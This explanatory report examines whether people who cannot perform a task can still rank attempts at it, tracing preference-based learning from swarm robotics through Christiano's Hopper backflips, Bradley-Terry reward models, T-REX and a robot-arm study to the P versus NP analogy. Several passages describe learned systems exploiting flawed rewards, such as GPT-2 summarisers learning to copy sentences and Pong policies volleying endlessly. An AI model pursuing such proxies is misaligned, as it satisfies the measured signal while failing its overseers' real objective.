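# Can someone who cannot solve a task still rank attempts at it?

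## What does the assumption say, and where does it come from?

Preference-based learning is a family of methods for training AI systems in which a person looks at two things a system has done and says which is better. A program uses many such comparisons to estimate what the person wants, then trains the system to do more of it. The person doesn't write a formula for the goal or perform the task. All of these methods therefore assume that someone who cannot do a task can still rank attempts at it. Roboticists relied on this assumption in the early 2010s, and companies that train chatbots rely on it now when they ask people to choose between two answers.

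In 2017, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to flip backwards, land upright and flip again. Nobody can steer Hopper's joints by hand quickly enough to do that, and it is hard to write a formula that gives a good backflip a high score and a bad one a low score. Yet most people can watch two short clips, one where the robot falls flat and one where it gets halfway round before it falls, and say which is closer to a backflip. Hopper learned to backflip reliably from 900 such comparisons in less than an hour (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*).

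### Terms

*Behaviour* here means whatever a system did or produced in one attempt, such as a robot's movement, a game, an answer or a program. The system's *policy* is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed and done so far. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of observations and actions. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the backflip clips, which lasted one to two seconds. A *reward function* gives each step a number, and the sum of these numbers over a trajectory is its score. Reinforcement learning, the standard technique for training a system by trial and error, adjusts the policy to raise that score.

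Papers use names such as expert, teacher, user and rater for the person who does the ranking. This report uses *judge* for all of them. A *comparison* is a judge's statement that one of two behaviours is better. Christiano and colleagues also let their judges call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the program left out the pairs that judges could not compare. The *true objective* is how well a behaviour actually reaches the goal, whether or not the judge can see it.

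The assumption is that the judge will usually prefer behaviour a to behaviour b when J(a) is greater than J(b), where J measures how well a behaviour does on the true objective. Authors differ on how often the judge must prefer the better behaviour, and for which pairs.

### From swarm robots to reward modelling

An early and explicit statement of the assumption came from swarm robotics, where many small and possibly unreliable robots have to achieve something together. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train such robots without a simulator. One existing alternative to a hand-written reward function was demonstration, in which an expert performs the task and a program either imitates her or infers her goal from her movements. Demonstration fails with a swarm because the expert can hardly put herself in the place of a robot whose sensors and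 movements differ from hers, and because she usually does not know what each robot should do. Akrour and colleagues compared the problem to designing an ant when one knows only what the colony has to achieve and must work backwards to the ant's behaviour. They therefore required only that the expert be able to tell which of two behaviours is "more able to reach the goal".

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) explained in *APRIL* that the expert cannot write the reward function either, because people set the goal for the whole swarm, while the reward has to go to the individual robot. That leaves "a knowledgeable person, only able to judge and rank". They hedged even this ability, writing that such a person is "still often able" to rank what the robot does.

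In the experiments of these two papers, a programmed rule ranked the attempts in place of a human expert. In a maze, it ranked a run higher if it came closer to the exit or reached it sooner. For two robots that had to explore an arena together, it counted the floor tiles that either robot visited while the other was near, which a human onlooker could not do by eye. In a simulated cancer treatment, it ranked highest the course that left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. These experiments tested whether a machine can learn from correct rankings, but not the assumption that people supply them.

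*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), by the same group with one more author, orders four kinds of help a person can give a learning machine by how much expertise each takes, from most to least. The right-hand column applies this order to the backflip.

| What the person must do | Method that asks for it | For the backflip |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a reward to every state | Reinforcement learning | Write a formula that scores each position and speed of the joints |
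| Demonstrate a solution | Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations | Drive the robot through a good flip |
| Correct an attempt | Co-active learning | Take a failed flip and repair the movement |
| Rank two attempts | Preference-based learning | Say which of two clips is closer to a flip |

The machine has to do more as the person does less. When the person does the least, the machine must build its own estimate of what the person wants and choose which attempts to show to improve that estimate.

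The ladder is a useful picture, but it treats expertise as a single quantity, which is only partly right. The top rung includes the bottom one in principle, because anyone who can put a correct number on every state can add up the numbers for two attempts and compare the totals. But the top rung doesn't include the second. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can write its reward function (one point for a win, nothing otherwise), even if they can't demonstrate good play. The second rung probably doesn't include the bottom one either. A cyclist can show how to ride and still be unsure which of two wobbling beginners is closer to riding.

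Ranking is the least demanding kind of help, but a person must still take the time to watch the attempts and rank them reliably. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that preference-based methods had so far relied on "dedicated experts" who do both. In a related workshop paper, *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag served as judges themselves for a real robot that had to drive up to another robot with its lights on. In one of five runs, the judge preferred an attempt that had spent significantly less time at the goal than its rival. The judges understood this task completely, so inability cannot explain the mistake. On the slides for that work, Akrour and colleagues changed their requirement from "a knowledgeable teacher" to "a knowledgeable and moderately reliable" one.

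Christiano and colleagues changed the judge more drastically, from the expert of the swarm papers to non-experts. They wanted a method that non-expert users could apply to "tasks for which we can only recognize the desired behavior". For most of their standard test tasks, they hired contractors who knew neither the simulated environments nor the algorithm. The contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and gave an answer every three to five seconds.

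DeepMind (2017) announced the work by saying that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough, and gave backflips as an example. But according to the paper, the authors themselves gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours. They were presumably not gymnasts, and in that sense were non-experts, though they knew exactly how the program would use their answers. The contractors' feedback is therefore better evidence for the claim about ordinary users.

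The word "recognize" also matters, because it means only knowing success when it appears. Ranking attempts requires more, since nothing succeeds early in training and the judge has to say which of two failures is better. When a robot is learning to flip, a judge who can recognize success can also rank failures. In other tasks, a judge may be able to do only the first. For example, a student with the answer key can recognize a correct solution to an equation but have no idea which of two wrong solutions was on the better track.

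A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the premise a numbered assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Reward modelling is their name for fitting a reward function to a user's feedback and then training a policy on it. Assumption 2 states that for many tasks people care about, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". By "easier" they meant requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something like the formal notions of difficulty in computer science. They made an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving one, but noted that the exception disappears if the user also wants an explanation.

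### One assumption or several?

These claims differ in strength. Akrour and colleagues required that a particular judge, on a particular task, can tell which of two behaviours gets closer to the goal. Christiano and colleagues widened this condition to judges without training, and stated it as an aim. Leike and colleagues made a general claim about tasks, which concerns relative effort.

Neither the condition nor Assumption 2 implies the other. Checking a three-hundred-page proof takes less work than finding it, which is consistent with Assumption 2, but most people can do neither. A judge can therefore satisfy Assumption 2 and still rank attempts no better than chance. The condition can also hold when Assumption 2 fails. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will always rank "Canberra" above "Sydney", even though judging the answer is no easier for her than giving it.

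Leike and colleagues concluded from their assumption that users could train agents to solve tasks they could not solve themselves. This requires evaluation to be easy enough for a given user in the time she has, which being easier than production does not guarantee. In the same paper, they acknowledge this problem, list tasks whose outcomes people struggle to evaluate at all, and conclude that reward modelling with unaided humans cannot solve them.

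Even the narrow condition can be met to different degrees. The strongest form requires the judge to rank every pair correctly, while the weakest requires her only to do slightly better than chance on average, which may be enough if her mistakes are not systematic and she makes many comparisons. The programmed experts of 2011 and 2012 met the strongest form by construction, except for ties. Human judges will fall somewhere below it, and saying only that people "can rank" attempts doesn't specify how far below.

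### Ways of being unable

"Cannot solve the task" is just as loose. A person can fail at a task for different reasons, and only some of them also prevent her from judging attempts at it.

The judge may lack the body or the speed to perform the task, as with Hopper and the swarm robot. Christiano and colleagues had this case in mind when they wrote about robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. Lacking the right body doesn't stop her from understanding the goal. If the movement is visible and slow enough to follow, her ranking should be about as good as that of someone who could perform it.

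The judge may also be unable to solve a task because she lacks the time to search for a solution. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The judge knows she could try every route, but that could take longer than her lifetime, and even the best known algorithms can take exponentially long in the worst case. Yet anyone can check a proposed trip by ticking off the points.

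Others cannot solve a task because they do not know the method. A dinner guest who has never made a soufflé can still tell one that has risen from one that has collapsed. Swarm robotics belongs here as well as under the missing body, since the expert knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do to achieve it. Such judges do best with finished results. The guest has little basis for ranking two failed attempts, or two that are still under way, because they differ in method, which she does not know.

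The most harmful inability is not understanding what counts as success. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, the internal activations of a neural network, and a new gene in an ecosystem. A layperson comparing two folded proteins can't tell which is better, but she can still choose one, and a program will still fit a reward function to her choices.

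The gene also belongs on the list because its effects come late. A judge may know what success would be and still be unable to see whether it has happened. Christiano and colleagues met a small version of this problem. The standard versions of their robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A person watching a video cannot see torque, so they removed the penalty. This was reasonable in an experiment on whether human preferences can replace a reward function. But an engineer who worries about wear on real motors cannot ignore torque, and her judges will unknowingly rank a smooth-looking movement above one that is gentler on the motors.

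Real tasks combine these obstacles. Someone comparing two long computer programs that she could not have written may lack time, not know the method and be unsure what the program should do in rare cases. People's success at judging backflips, when they lacked only the physical ability to do one, is weak evidence that she can judge the programs.

### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

Whether a judge meets the condition depends on her *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which she prefers the behaviour that is better by the true objective. This accuracy depends on the set of pairs as well as the judge. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues pointed to two stretches of training in which judges have trouble. At the start, every attempt is so poor that none seems worth preferring. Near the end, the attempts are all good and differ little, so mistakes become likely. A judge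 who ranks 90% of pairs correctly in the middle of training may do much worse at the start or near the end.

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the true objective, but people mostly use preference-based learning when they can't write that objective down. So researchers often report something they can measure instead, and two such quantities are easily mistaken for accuracy.

*Agreement* is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same answer, and it loosely limits how accurate they can be. If there are no ties, exactly one judge is right on each pair where they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong on each pair where they agree. If they agree on a share g of the pairs, their average accuracy must therefore lie between (1 − g)/2 and (1 + g)/2. With 80% agreement, that range is 10% to 90%. Low agreement means that at least one judge is often wrong. High agreement doesn't establish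 high accuracy, because two people who share a misconception will also agree.

A judge is *consistent* if her answers fit together and stay the same when she is asked again. If she prefers a to b and b to c, she should prefer a to c, and she should still do so tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. That is a good reason to ask for comparisons, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are correct, because a judge can consistently apply the wrong criterion.

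In the introduction to their 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues called a user competent if her preferences are consistent with her goal, and consistent if her preferences are consistent with one another. They observed that a computer cannot distinguish the two from her preferences alone. Suppose a judge of backflips always favours the clip in which the robot jumps higher, whether or not it turns. She gives the same answer when shown the same pair again, her preferences never form a cycle, and a program can predict them almost perfectly. But a robot trained on those predictions will learn to jump, not necessarily to flip.

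A judge who ranks every pair correctly is also consistent, so if her answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. But consistent answers don't show that her ranking matches the goal. Checking whether a consistent judge is competent requires information from outside the comparisons, such as a score, a physical test or a better-informed judge.

OpenAI encountered this difference when it used 60,000 human labels to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write summaries. *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* reports that the labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the source text, and the models learned to copy. This satisfied the labellers' preferences, but the researchers had a different objective in mind and wanted summaries. The labellers ranked well by the objective they were given. OpenAI had asked them only to make sure that the summaries were accurate,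 and a copied sentence is as accurate as its source. More labels of the same kind would only have confirmed the preference for copying.

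## How can comparisons teach a machine what the judge cannot do?

When a judge says that one clip looks more like a backflip than another, the machine learns something about the goal but not how to reach it. It has to work that out by trial and error, mostly through attempts that no one watches.

### The training loop

In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, training repeats six steps.

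1. The policy acts. Its settings are random at first, so Hopper twitches and falls over.
2. A program cuts short clips out of the resulting trajectories and shows them to the judge in pairs.
3. The judge picks the better clip in each pair.
4. The program fits a *reward model* to all the comparisons so far. This is a neural network that takes in what the robot observed and did at one moment and returns a number. Fitting it means adjusting it until the clips that the judge preferred get higher totals than the clips she rejected.
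5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour gets higher totals from the reward model.
6. The changed policy produces new behaviours, and the program shows the judge clips of those.

The steps actually run side by side, and nearly all the practice happens in step 5, where the reward model stands in for the judge. Christiano and colleagues also trained policies to play Atari games, old video games that researchers use as a standard test. Each policy practised for 50 million time steps. The judges made 5,500 comparisons per game, each between two clips of 25 time steps, so they saw at most 275,000 time steps, or about half a percent of the policy's practice.

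Training can go badly wrong without step 6. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. A judge could have ranked these volleys below a winning shot if she had seen them.

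The program also has to choose which pairs to show the judge. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models to different random samples of the comparisons and picked the pairs on which the three disagreed most, since the judge's answers about those pairs should be more informative. The method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. *DAPPER* (2025), a method for four-legged robots, instead favours pairs that a person can easily tell apart. The two aims can conflict, because the pair that would teach the reward model most may be one the judge finds hard to rank.

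### Why the judge's own skill is not a ceiling

A machine that copies a demonstrator will usually do no better than the demonstrator, but one that learns from comparisons has no demonstrator to copy. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) reports that 11 numbers describe Hopper's state at each moment, and the policy must respond with 3 numbers that drive its joints. The simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues used act between 10 and 40 times a second. A judge supplies none of these joint commands. The reinforcement learning algorithm finds them by trying variations and keeping those that raise the predicted reward.

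Suppose Hopper fails three times, turning 30, 90 and 180 degrees before it falls, and the judge ranks the larger turns higher. A reward model that gives more reward for more rotation fits her answers. It also gives a full turn more reward than anything she has seen, so the algorithm will search for movements that turn further. She doesn't need to know how to get from 180 degrees to 360. If Hopper then turns all the way round but lands on its head, she can rank that clip below one in which it lands on its foot. To fit that answer, the reward will also have to depend on how Hopper lands.

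The judge also doesn't need to know which action made an attempt better. She compares whole clips, each containing dozens of actions. The reward model has to fit many comparisons with a single function, so it can't assign much reward to a twitch that appears equally often in good and bad clips. The reinforcement learning algorithm then finds which earlier actions tend to lead to the rewarded moments. Hopper must crouch before it can jump, and a judge who has never noticed the crouch can still teach Hopper to do it, because policies that crouch will rotate further.

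There is direct evidence that a machine can become better at a task than the people who train it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe an experiment with Deep TAMER, a system in which a person watches the machine and marks its actions as good or bad as they happen. The trainers also did the task themselves, and the machine ended up better at it than they were. They gave marks rather than comparisons, but in both cases the machine searches for what to do and a person judges its attempts.

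The judge's ability to tell attempts apart still limits what the machine can learn. When two flips look equally good to her, the machine can't learn from her answers which to prefer, even if one is better by the true objective.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects its scores to the judge's answers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which closely resembles the Elo rating system in chess. The gap between two clips' scores gives the chance that the judge prefers one of them, just as the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

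Write R₁ for the total reward that the reward model gives to clip 1, added up over all its steps, and R₂ for the total of clip 2. The probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is then

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

The probability that the judge prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If the totals are equal, she is equally likely to choose either clip. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, she chooses it with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%.

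As the lead grows, the formula's probability approaches 100%, but people sometimes press the wrong key or look away even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. This model is crude because it treats every pair alike. For a lead of 1, the probability becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%.

| Lead of the better clip | Chance that the judge prefers it | The same, with 10% random answers |
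|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95% |

In real training, the program knows the judge's answers and has to find the scores. It does this by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [ μ(1) log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ(2) log P(2 ≻ 1) ].

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the judge preferred clip 1, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0, and if she called the clips equally good, both are ½. Each comparison adds a penalty, which is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the judge's answer. If clip 1 leads by 1, as in the earlier example, the penalty without the allowance for random answers is 0.31 if the judge preferred clip 1 and 1.31 if she preferred clip 2. The program changes the network's settings a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the total.

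The allowance for random answers matters most when one clip is obviously better. Suppose one clip's score is 10 higher and the judge picks the other by accident. The plain formula gives this answer a penalty of 10, so a few such slips could force the program to distort scores that were right. With the allowance, the penalty is only about 3.

The program can learn how much better a judge finds one clip than another only if her choices between them vary. If she prefers one clip in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by about 1, and if she prefers it in 88, the best difference is about 2. If she prefers it every time, the program learns only the order, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Designers then have to limit the gap by other means, such as a penalty on large settings in the network.

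The formula has no term for the true objective. It also scores a clip by adding up the values of its steps, regardless of their order. It leaves out what happens after the clip ends, which can mislead when a move's benefit comes later.

### Fifteen answers from a perfect expert

*APRIL*, the 2012 algorithm of Akrour and colleagues, needed far fewer comparisons, though on much simpler problems. After each new attempt, the expert said only whether it beat the best one so far. The algorithm described an attempt by the share of time the machine spent in each of several kinds of situation, which a program had identified from the sensor and motor readings. It scored the attempt by adding up these shares, each multiplied by a weight.

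The task was then to find the right weights. If an attempt that spent much of its time against a wall loses to one that didn't, and the two are otherwise alike, then weights that favour walls can't be right. After a few answers, many sets of weights still fit. To choose the next attempt u, APRIL estimates

E[ max( w·u, w·b ) ],

where b is the best attempt so far, w·u is the score of u under the weights w, and E is the average over all the weights that still fit. An attempt can rank high on this measure because it is likely to be good, or because it would be excellent under some of the weights that the expert's answers have not yet ruled out. Computing the exact average would take too long, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it with one typical set of weights for the case in which the new attempt wins and another for the case in which it loses.

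They tested APRIL on two standard problems. In the mountain car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to get out of a valley. In the cancer task, the policy sets a simulated patient's drug dose each month for a year. A high dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and over time tumour growth and toxicity make each other worse. The policies were small neural networks, with 37 adjustable numbers for the car and 397 for the patient.

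Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which began with an expert's demonstration of each task. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round on the cancer task and after an average of seven rounds on the mountain car task. APRIL started without a demonstration and caught up after about 15 yes-or-no comparisons on both tasks, averaged over 101 runs.

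But the expert who gave those answers was a programmed rule, as in the group's 2011 maze experiment. On the mountain car, the rule preferred the attempt that reached the top soonest or, if none did, the one that came closest. The experiment therefore showed only that a learner with a perfect judge needs very few answers on problems of this size.

### What happened with human judges

Christiano and colleagues replaced the expert with people and had them compare short clips instead of whole attempts. The short clips let the team collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues with less than ten times as much human time. For most tasks they ran the system twice, once with human answers and once with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The difference between the results shows how much human mistakes hurt performance.

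| Tasks | Human comparisons | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Ant and two pendulum tasks | 700 each | Contractors |
| Reacher and Cheetah, two more simulated robots | 700 each | One of the authors |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | The authors |
| Cheetah moving forward on one leg | 800 | The authors |
| Driving level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | The authors |

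On the robot tasks, policies trained on 700 perfect comparisons did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, 700 human comparisons were as useful as about 350 to 700 perfect ones.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers did clearly better than perfect ones, mostly because of the instructions the researchers gave the contractors. Contractors were asked to prefer the clip in which the robot stood upright and to consider its speed only to break ties. This taught walking better than the standard reward, which also had a bonus for staying upright but a less useful one. The instructions for the other robots were just as specific. For Hopper, contractors had to look first at how far the joint at its centre moved to the right, and then at how high it was. They had to watch closely, but they did not have to work out what good movement is, because the researchers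 had told them.

The Atari instructions left more to the judges. They also told the judges to start by playing the game for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. So these judges had at least attempted the task, although five minutes of practice wouldn't make them good at it. Training on human answers usually worked about as well as training on the same number of perfect answers, or slightly worse, and often matched training on 40% fewer perfect answers. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human answers fell short because contractors made mistakes, applied different standards from one another, or worked at such an uneven pace that too many comparisons came from the same stage of training.

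The racing game Enduro is the most encouraging case. The player scores by overtaking cars, but a machine that starts by steering at random hardly ever overtakes one, so the score gives it almost no feedback. The instructions told contractors only to prefer passing cars and not being passed. They were given no rule for ranking unsuccessful attempts, yet they tended to favour clips in which the car was getting closer to passing another. The policy trained on their comparisons did better than one that the same kind of algorithm had trained on the game's own score.

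In Qbert, by contrast, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, and Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to evaluate. But they ran each human experiment only once, so some of the differences between games may be due to luck.

The last three tasks in the table had no score to check against, and the evidence for them is a set of videos. The car in Enduro, for example, stays almost exactly level with the others for much of the game, but has trouble when the background changes. The authors judged these clips themselves, so the videos are weak evidence about a judge who has to work from a description.

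### Going beyond the best example

In all these experiments, the judge could correct the machine as it improved. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) tests a harder case, in which the judge ranks a few poor attempts and gives no further feedback. Its method, T-REX, starts with 12 ranked attempts at each Atari game, which give 66 pairs. It cuts these into thousands of pairs of shorter clips and assumes that a clip from a better attempt is better than a clip from a worse one. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, but there are enough labels to fit a reward model despite the errors. T-REX then trains a policy on this model.

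In the main experiment, half-trained policies made the attempts, and the attempts' true scores determined the ranking. In seven of eight games, T-REX scored higher than the best attempt it was given, and in four it scored more than twice as high. It can do this because it learns what increases from the worst attempt to the best and trains a policy to get more of it, instead of copying the attempts.

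Brown and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rank the same games. The workers read a short description of the game's goal and watched two videos side by side. The researchers collected six answers for each pair and used the majority answer, dropping the pair if the vote was tied or most workers were unsure.

| Game | Best attempt shown | T-REX with correct ranking | Accuracy of the workers' majority vote | T-REX with the workers' ranking |
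|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the workers' ranking, T-REX still beat the best attempt in five of the eight games. The scores make the method look a little better than it is, because Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs. Their table is a rare case in which ranking accuracy and the result of training are reported together, and higher accuracy didn't always come with a better result. T-REX beat the best attempt at Beam Rider using a vote that was right on only 63% of pairs, but failed to do so at Hero with 77.6%. It also failed at Hero with a perfect ranking,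 so better judges would not have helped. In Enduro, the workers' mistakes probably caused the failure, since the correct ranking led to a good policy and theirs to a useless one.

These failures, which happened despite correct rankings, show that extrapolation breaks down when the quality that separates a terrible attempt from a poor one is not the same quality that separates a good attempt from an excellent one. In Pong, the two were not quite the same. The reward model came to score long games without a clear winner higher, presumably because the better of the weak players kept the ball in play for longer. Christiano and colleagues saw similar endless volleys when they stopped asking for comparisons, and in both cases no judge ranked the new behaviour.

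T-REX also did badly in games where a player has to find a way through a maze and balance several aims at once, such as Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. When Brown and colleagues trained it on human novices' attempts, it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the novices' best was 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where their best was 1,360. In the simpler Video Pinball, it scored about 20,000, compared with the novices' best of 4,210. On the simulated Ant, where the learned reward followed the true one only loosely, the best attempt covered a distance of 55 and the trained policy only 7.

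Sometimes a judge isn't necessary. In another experiment on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked a learning machine's attempts by time, assuming that later ones were better, and mostly got results comparable to those from the correct ranking. This supports the method but weakens the case for human judges. If sorting by time alone can produce a good policy, then a good policy doesn't prove that the judge ranked with much insight.

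### Human comparisons on a real robot arm

Simulated robots can fail millions of times in training, which is impractical for real ones. To save human effort, recent work in robotics often has pretrained AI models make the comparisons, as *MAPL* (2026) describes. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, kept human judges and used a real robot arm, which had to set a table, put toast on a plate, fold a pair of shorts and place a cube in a chosen bowl. They recorded between 128 and 400 attempts per task for the judges to compare. They then used the reward model to score recorded attempts, rather than letting the arm practise against it. They trained the policy to reproduce behaviour that matched a given score, then set high scores as its target.

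When judges gave one overall answer per pair, the arm succeeded in 33% of trials on average, barely more than the 31% for a policy that only imitated the recordings. Collecting several times as many overall answers raised the figure only to 34%. Torne and colleagues then had judges compare each pair separately on several qualities, such as speed, smoothness and care, and fitted a reward model to score each one. The average success rate rose to 75%. They ran 20 trials per task with each method, so the figures for single tasks are rough, but the gap in the average is far too large to be chance.

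The toast task shows what went wrong with the overall answers. In one attempt the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. A judge can easily say which attempt was cleaner and which got the toast onto the plate. To say which was better overall, she has to weigh cleanliness against getting the toast onto the plate, and she may weigh them differently next time. The robot plated the toast in at most 10% of trials with overall answers and in 70% with separate ones.

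Anyone who can judge these tasks can also do them by hand, so the experiment doesn't test judges who lack the skill. It does show that people who understand a task completely can still give comparisons that teach a machine very little, if they have to combine several judgements into one to answer the question.

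## Why would judging be easier than doing, and when is it not?

Preference-based learning promises most when the judge, unlike those in the toast experiment, could not have done the task herself. The argument that she can still rank attempts at it goes like this:

1. On many tasks, checking an attempt takes less time, effort or insight than making a good one.
2. The checking is easy enough for this particular judge.
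3. She can check every property of the attempt that matters.
4. She can therefore tell a better attempt from a worse one, even if she could have made neither.

Leike and colleagues assumed that checking is usually easier than doing, and we have seen that it can be easier and still too hard for a given judge. We have yet to ask why anyone should expect checking to be easier, and whether a judge can check everything that matters.

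### Quick to check, slow to find

The most exact version of the idea comes from computer science. Suppose a planner has to seat 100 wedding guests, each on the left or right of the aisle. Every guest lists three wishes, such as "I sit on the left" or "my cousin sits on the right", and is happy if at least one comes true. Anyone can check a finished seating plan by going through the 100 lists. Finding a plan that satisfies everyone may be much harder, because there are about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) possible plans. A computer that tried a billion plans a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods solve most cases of this size quickly, but nobody has shown that any method stays quick on every case as the guest list grows.

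Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. Formally, the question is whether any plan satisfies everyone, and such a plan is the evidence for a "yes". NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has evidence that can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³ for n guests. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve that quickly without evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are outside P. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are quicker to check than to find, however clever the finder is.

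Nobody has published an accepted proof of this belief. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated the question as open in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

But the gap may be narrower than most of the field supposed. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially, which means roughly that each additional guest multiplies it by at least some fixed factor greater than one. In October 2026, OpenAI published a disproof written by one of its models. If the disproof holds, the time grows more slowly. That can make an enormous difference, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ while 2 to the power √100 is only 1,024. But Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithm still isn't quick in the sense that defines P, so it leaves P versus NP open.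 Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that two of the people who formulated the hypothesis are examining the proof with a colleague, and that they have warned that their involvement does not certify it.

All this concerns the hardest cases of exactly defined problems, so it is only an analogy for judging a business plan. It also doesn't cover ranking failed attempts, where one attempt can look better than another but be further from a solution. For example, a seating plan with two unhappy guests might need forty people to change sides before everyone is content, while a plan with five unhappy guests might need only three.

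### Easy to write, impossible to check

The analogy is limited because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The claim that checking is easier than finding in NP therefore covers only problems selected for being easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than finding.

Judging can be harder than doing, as with the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. A beginner can do this with one line that prints the number 5. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H answers that D halts, and halts if H answers that D runs for ever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

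Single programs can be hard to judge too. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether this program halts means settling Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that no such number exists.

Checking can be harder than solving here because many different programs count as a success. If a question has a single right answer, checking can't be harder than solving, since the checker can work out the answer and see whether the two match. If there are many right answers, her own solution doesn't tell her whether a different one is right. She can solve the task by writing a simple program that prints 5, but to check someone else's program she has to work out what it prints, however complicated it is.

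The producer may also know something that the checker doesn't. Anyone with a computer can multiply two secret 500-digit primes in a fraction of a second. But a checker who sees only the result has no publicly known way to determine within her lifetime whether it is the product of exactly two primes. If the producer also gives her the two primes, she can check almost at once.

Judging seems easier than doing in many everyday cases. Refereeing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, and most people can tell whether an app is useful to them without being able to program. But these examples come from a selected group too, because people tend to delegate work that they can check. Refereeing is also manageable partly because nobody expects the referee to catch every mistake.

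### Sending back what one cannot check

Unlike Turing, however, a human judge needs only a verdict on the program in front of her, not a method that works on every possible program. Most programs that people write for a purpose are nothing like D. If a program contains no loops and never calls itself, it halts, and she can see this by reading it. When she can't tell, she can refuse the program and ask for another, just as a customer who ordered a plank at least two metres long can ask for a longer one if she can't tell whether the one on the counter is slightly too short.

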